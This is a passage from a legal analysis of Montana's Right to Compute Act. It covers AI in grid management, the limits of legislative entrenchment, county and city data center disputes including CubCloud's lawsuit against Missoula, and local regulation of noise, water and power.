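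Whether the AI is "critical" is less certain. Cutting off power to a hospital is plainly a consequential decision in ordinary English, but under a definition like Colorado's, the utility could argue that the system manages electrical load and does not decide what any particular customer may receive. A court would probably prefer the ordinary meaning, because the narrower one would leave section 4 with almost nothing to regulate.

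The utility might also escape the duty by giving the AI a smaller formal role. If the system forecasts demand and an engineer then sets the generators, the utility can call the forecast a preparatory task. If the engineer writes a schedule and the AI refines it, the AI is improving the result of a completed human activity, which is another exemption. If the engineer accepts every recommendation without checking it, the AI is in control in practice, but the exemptions could still apply because they depend on what the system is "intended" to do.

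If the duty does apply, the act requires the utility to have a reasonable policy, whereas the January bill would have required it to keep the ability to run the grid without the AI and to test its plan for doing so. A judge might well find a policy without any manual fallback unreasonable, but only if someone sued. The utility could also argue that it already complies, because grid operators prepare emergency plans under mandatory federal reliability standards. Those standards may give the utility a stronger reason to prepare for failures than section 4 does.

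A state agency that wanted to restore the shutdown requirement would have to satisfy section 3. The January bill would have helped the agency, because its first example of a compelling interest was ensuring that operators could shut down AI-controlled facilities and return them to human control. Zolnikov's amendment replaced that example with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. The list is open-ended, so the agency could still argue that preventing a blackout is a compelling interest. But the utility would point out that the legislature had considered a shutdown requirement and chosen a written policy instead, and would offer that policy as the less restrictive alternative.

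## Whom the act can bind: constitutional law and the data center disputes

Read literally, section 3 of the act applies the same strict test to a future statute, a state agency's rule and a city's zoning ordinance. In practice the act can restrain agencies and local governments, but it cannot bind a later legislature.

### Frazier's case for a stricter test

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who once lived in Helena, makes the fullest legal argument for the act in the Appleseed AI essay. He says that under rational basis review, judges uphold most economic laws if they can imagine a reason for them, which gives legislators little incentive to collect evidence. He compares this to an office where the boss, on a hunch, orders the sales staff to write to customers by hand. The vice president sees convincing evidence that the policy will reduce sales but keeps it because she can imagine reasons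 for it, such as better cybersecurity.

He expects the act to change this. Montana's lawmakers would have to identify a compelling objective and show that they had considered less intrusive ways to achieve it. A court could no longer uphold a law by guessing that it might protect children or reduce bias.

Frazier accurately describes the ordinary test as the US Supreme Court applied it in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). But his essay is mainly about legislatures, and the legislature is the only body that can exempt itself from the act.

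He also objects that one state's AI laws can end up governing people in other states. The act does not prevent this, because it applies only to governments in Montana. A Billings company that sells software in Colorado must still follow Colorado's rules there.

### A later state statute

Courts have long rejected entrenchment, in which one legislature tries to bind later ones by ordinary statute. The US Supreme Court stated the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), it added that Congress can exempt a new law from an older one either expressly or by implication. These are federal cases, but a Montana court would almost certainly follow the same principle.

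If the 2027 legislature ordered safety tests for powerful AI models, a company might sue under the Right to Compute Act, arguing that the tests are not narrowly tailored. The judge would first try to reconcile the two statutes, perhaps by interpreting an unclear testing requirement narrowly. If they still conflicted, the testing law would prevail because it is later and more specific. Section 1-2-102 of Montana's code gives a particular provision priority over a general one that is inconsistent with it. The legislature would not have to produce the evidence that Frazier expects, or even mention the act.

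The legislature could also declare in its findings that the tests were necessary and narrowly tailored, or make it unlawful to release an untested model. Section 3 protects only "lawful purposes", and the legislature decides what is lawful, so the section does little to limit the legislature.

The act may still influence legislators through political pressure, which a court cannot enforce. Opponents of an AI bill can cite the act in committee, and the bill's sponsor may gather better evidence in response.

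A constitutional amendment would have bound later legislatures. In Montana, two-thirds of all 150 legislators can propose one, and the voters then decide. The act received 111 votes on third reading across the two chambers, 11 more than are needed to propose an amendment, though some legislators might have voted differently on one.

### What the constitution already protects

In the act's *Legislative findings* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), the legislature claims that the state constitution already protects a right to compute. Judges may consider that claim, but they decide what the constitution means.

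Even if Montana's legislature is wrong about the constitution, it can use the act to order agencies and cities to meet a strict test, much as Congress did for the federal government in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. Congress passed that act in 1993 to require strict scrutiny of laws that substantially burden religious practice, after the Supreme Court had adopted a weaker test. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not redefine a constitutional right and impose its definition on the states. The federal act still applies to the federal government as an ordinary statute, and the Court enforced it against federal drug officials in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006).

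Without the act, computing would receive much less protection as property. Montana courts treat the rights listed in Article II as fundamental and usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that infringe them, but not every business regulation infringes such a right. In *Wiser v. State* (2006), the Montana Supreme Court held that the right to pursue employment does not include a right to a particular occupation free of regulation. It relied on that distinction in *Montana Cannabis Industry Association v. State* (2012) to call for rational basis review of limits on selling medical marijuana. Courts have given zoning similar deference since the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926).

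Free speech law offers stronger protection, but mostly for software. Federal appeals courts held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. But in *Corley*, the court applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny to a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did rather than what it expressed. A court could take a similar approach to a rule on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The status of a chatbot's answers is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that they are speech.

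A data center is further from speech than its software is. Two US Supreme Court cases show where courts might draw the line. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, which supports the right-to-compute movement's comparison with the printing press. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), however, it allowed officials to close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, since the nuisance law they used had nothing to do with books. A limit on a data center's noise resembles that nuisance law much more than it resembles the tax on paper and ink.

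On the narrower reading of the ambiguous clause in section 3, the act adds little, because courts already strictly review many infringements of property and expression rights. A judge who wants the act to have a practical effect therefore has a good reason to choose the broader reading.

### Agency rules and local ordinances

An agency has only the powers that statutes give it, and a Montana court can strike down a rule that conflicts with a statute. An AI rule that an agency issues under its general authority over public safety must satisfy the act, but if the legislature specifically ordered the rule, the agency can argue that the order prevails over the act.

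Local governments are also subordinate to the legislature. Under Article XI, section 6 of the constitution, even a city with a self-government charter, such as Missoula, may not exercise a power that state law prohibits. Two recent cases confirm the extent of the state's power over local governments. In *Cottonwood v. State* (2024), the Montana Supreme Court held 5–2 that limits on local self-government also limit what residents can enact by initiative. In March 2026, the court decided *Montanans Against Irresponsible Densification v. State*, a challenge to several 2023 laws on zoning and land use, in an opinion by Baker (2026). According to inversecondemnation's *YIMBY v. NIMBY in Montana Supreme Court* (2026), by a lawyer whose firm represented two parties in the case, the court upheld the laws against an equal protection claim.

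The act's definitions name ordinances, counties, cities and towns, so a city would have a weak argument that the title of the act's chapter in the code, "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property", limits it to state agencies. The "lawful purposes" argument is also weaker for a city than for the legislature. If any ordinance could make a use unlawful and so remove it from the act, listing ordinances among the restricted actions would have been pointless. A court would probably ask whether the use was lawful apart from the ordinance under challenge.

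The act therefore works more like a state limit on lower levels of government than like a constitutional right. A resident or company that defeats a city ordinance under the act is still as free of that ordinance as if the constitution had forbidden it, but the legislature can repeal that protection.

### Yellowstone County and Butte

In August 2025, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center near Broadview, in Yellowstone County. Mountain Journal reported that it would use far more electricity than the rest of Montana, although Quantica said it would pay for the additional power. Residents soon filled county commission meetings with complaints about water and energy rates. Commission chair Mark Morse told Vanderby that the county was unsure of its powers under the act and was "between a rock and a hard spot".

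Kassi Salberg, a Broadview resident, led a petition to require approval from two-thirds of registered voters before anyone could build or expand a data center. It eventually collected more than 7,000 signatures. Drew (2026) reported in *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* that Deputy County Attorney Steve Williams told commissioners in July that the initiative was probably invalid under *Treasure County v. Edlund*. In that case, the Montana Supreme Court ruled that a citizens' initiative on wind farms exceeded the county's zoning authority.

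The commissioners voted unanimously to take the initiative to court. They argued in their lawsuit that it "exceeds the county's statutory authority" (quoted in KXLF's *Broadview citizens still pursuing to have voters approve data centers*). Solberg called the decision to sue "Big Government at its most obvious". *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center* (Tollefson, 2026) reported that the county sued in October over a newer initiative, which would require the county to disclose its communications with the data center industry.

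The original petition would also have had trouble under the act. It would have let voters reject even a quiet, water-efficient data center for any reason, and approval by two-thirds of all registered voters, including those who stay home, would be extremely hard to get. But a court could reject the petition under *Edlund* without considering the act. The evidence from Yellowstone County shows that the act made officials uncertain about their powers, which is a real harm, but not that it defeated a rule the county would otherwise have adopted.

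The act does not appear to have played a role in the dispute in Butte, where the group 406 People First sued after officials rejected more than 4,500 signatures for a vote on data centers. Thompson (2026), in *Butte activist group sues county, seeks right to vote*, attributed the dispute to a petition deadline.

### Missoula County's moratorium

Missoula County was much more confident in its authority. In March 2026, the Idaho company Krambu applied to put an AI data center using up to 29 megawatts in an old mill at Bonner. The property owner withdrew his support in July after hearing from the public, and that week the county commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium on building or expanding data centers. Planning director Karen Hughes told the Missoula Current that she knew of no state regulations limiting the county's authority to tighten its rules.

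Hughes's answer was too confident, because the act plainly covers county zoning. A moratorium is a restriction on computing, and it stops small, clean projects along with large ones. The county could reply that a temporary pause was the least restrictive way to prevent harm while it studied permanent rules. The US Constitution gives governments considerable room for such pauses. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to development was not automatically a taking of property. The act sets a stricter test, but nobody appears to have challenged the county's moratorium under it.

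The county finished its study in October. Staff had considered options from a complete ban to contracts in which developers promise benefits to the community. They favored zoning changes and cooperation with other governments as the most promising and "least legally fraught" option, according to *Missoula County's data center study is in. Now the hard part* (Sakariassen, 2026). *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations* (Fairbanks, 2026) reports that the commissioners unanimously accepted the study in November and told staff to draft new zoning rules. If someone challenges those rules, the county will have a record of the problems it found and the alternatives it considered, which is roughly what Frazier wants from legislators.

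### CubCloud's lawsuit against the city

The county's moratorium did not apply inside Missoula's city limits. The Flathead Beacon reported that the city's new code already required data centers to get a rezoning. But the city counted a facility as a data center only if computing took up at least half of it, so a large warehouse could have filled 45% of its floor with servers and avoided the requirement.

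In October 2026, the city council broadened the definition to close what city staff called a "loophole," according to Weiss (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*. The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, not on floor area. CubCloud AI, a local company whose computers occupy about 20% of its building, had complied with the old rule, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The company says the new rule prevents it from expanding.

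CubCloud sued on 4 November, in the first reported case under the act. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market group in Arizona, represents it through the Big Sky Legal Project, which has a page on the website of the Frontier Institute, the think tank behind the bill. CubCloud argues that the ordinance serves no compelling interest and is not narrowly tailored. Goldwater's Dave Roland said in a press release, quoted by Fairbanks, that the city considers data centers "the wrong type of business". He argued that an ordinance aimed at noise, light or pollution would not have covered CubCloud.

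City Attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the ordinance once CubCloud served it with the lawsuit. No formal answer or ruling appears to have been reported by early December, so the city's legal arguments are still unknown.

The city's best argument is probably the narrower reading of section 3. It could say that zoning a business has never by itself infringed a fundamental right to property, and that a land use ordinance does not restrict expression. It could add that CubCloud is still free to compute and needs a rezoning only to expand at that location. The company would reply that the act covers permits and conditions, and that the act's fourth example of a compelling interest mentions data centers. The legislature would have had little need for that example if the act did not cover ordinary zoning of data centers.

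If the strict test applies, the city will probably lose. It had a good reason to change the old definition, but it could have set a limit on electricity use, cooling equipment or noise that covered the 45% warehouse but not a small company. To justify restricting CubCloud, it would need evidence that even modest expansions cause serious harm. Under rational basis review, the city would very likely win, because a council can reasonably prefer a simple rule to a precise one.

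Council member Kristen Jordan is preparing another proposal, a two-year moratorium on data centers in heavy industrial zones. It could also conflict with Zolnikov's 2023 mining law, which protects cryptocurrency miners in industrial zones.

### Noise, water and power

How much the act's nuisance exception helps a local government depends on the complaint.

Noise limits fit the act's nuisance exception best. Svein Newman, who co-wrote Missoula County's study, said noise had become the top complaint in places with data centers, and residents often describe a low hum that most municipal noise ordinances don't address. The county could limit low-frequency sound at the property line and require measurements before and after a data center opens. Because the act refers to actions that "prevent" nuisances, the county could act before one occurs. Reason's fear that a hostile council could misuse the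 exception is less serious for a rule like this, which an operator can satisfy by installing quieter equipment. A total ban would be much harder to defend because it would also exclude data centers that nobody can hear.

Water pollution and heavy water use raise different legal problems. Contaminating a neighbor's well or a stream is a classic nuisance. Drew reported that a data center in Wyoming had contaminated Cheyenne's wastewater with a rare bacterium, which led officials to tighten discharge rules. In Montana, water rights and state permits mainly govern heavy use. A county that wanted to cap consumption would probably need to show another compelling interest, and might cite the right to a clean and healthful environment, which is in the same section of the constitution as the property right behind the act. The Montana Supreme Court called that environmental right fundamental in *Montana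 Environmental Information Center v. Department of Environmental Quality* (1999) and relied on it again in *Held v. State* (2024).

The exception helps least with electricity bills. Diesel generators can create a nuisance through noise and exhaust, but a higher bill does not interfere with someone's land. The Missoula study put the average data center's demand at 40 megawatts, roughly as much as all the homes in the city use. That demand may justify rules on who pays for new power lines and generation, but those decisions belong mostly to the state's utility regulator.

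### The 2027 session

Local officials have reason to expect more help from voters than from the legislature. In a September 2026 poll, nearly three in four Montana voters opposed new data centers nearby. The poll would not help Missoula in court, because unpopularity is not a compelling interest, but it could influence legislators when they meet in January. County Commissioner Josh Slotnick was doubtful, saying the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".

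No bill to amend or repeal the act appears to have been reported. *Data Centers 101* (2026), a presentation by Montana Legislature staff, lists ideas for 2027 that include special electricity rates for very large users and mandatory reporting of data centers' power and water use. The staff estimated that data centers could add 1,400 megawatts or more to the state's electricity demand. Data center companies could not use the act to overturn such measures if the legislature enacted them itself, but any measure it left to cities and counties without clear instructions could be challenged in court.
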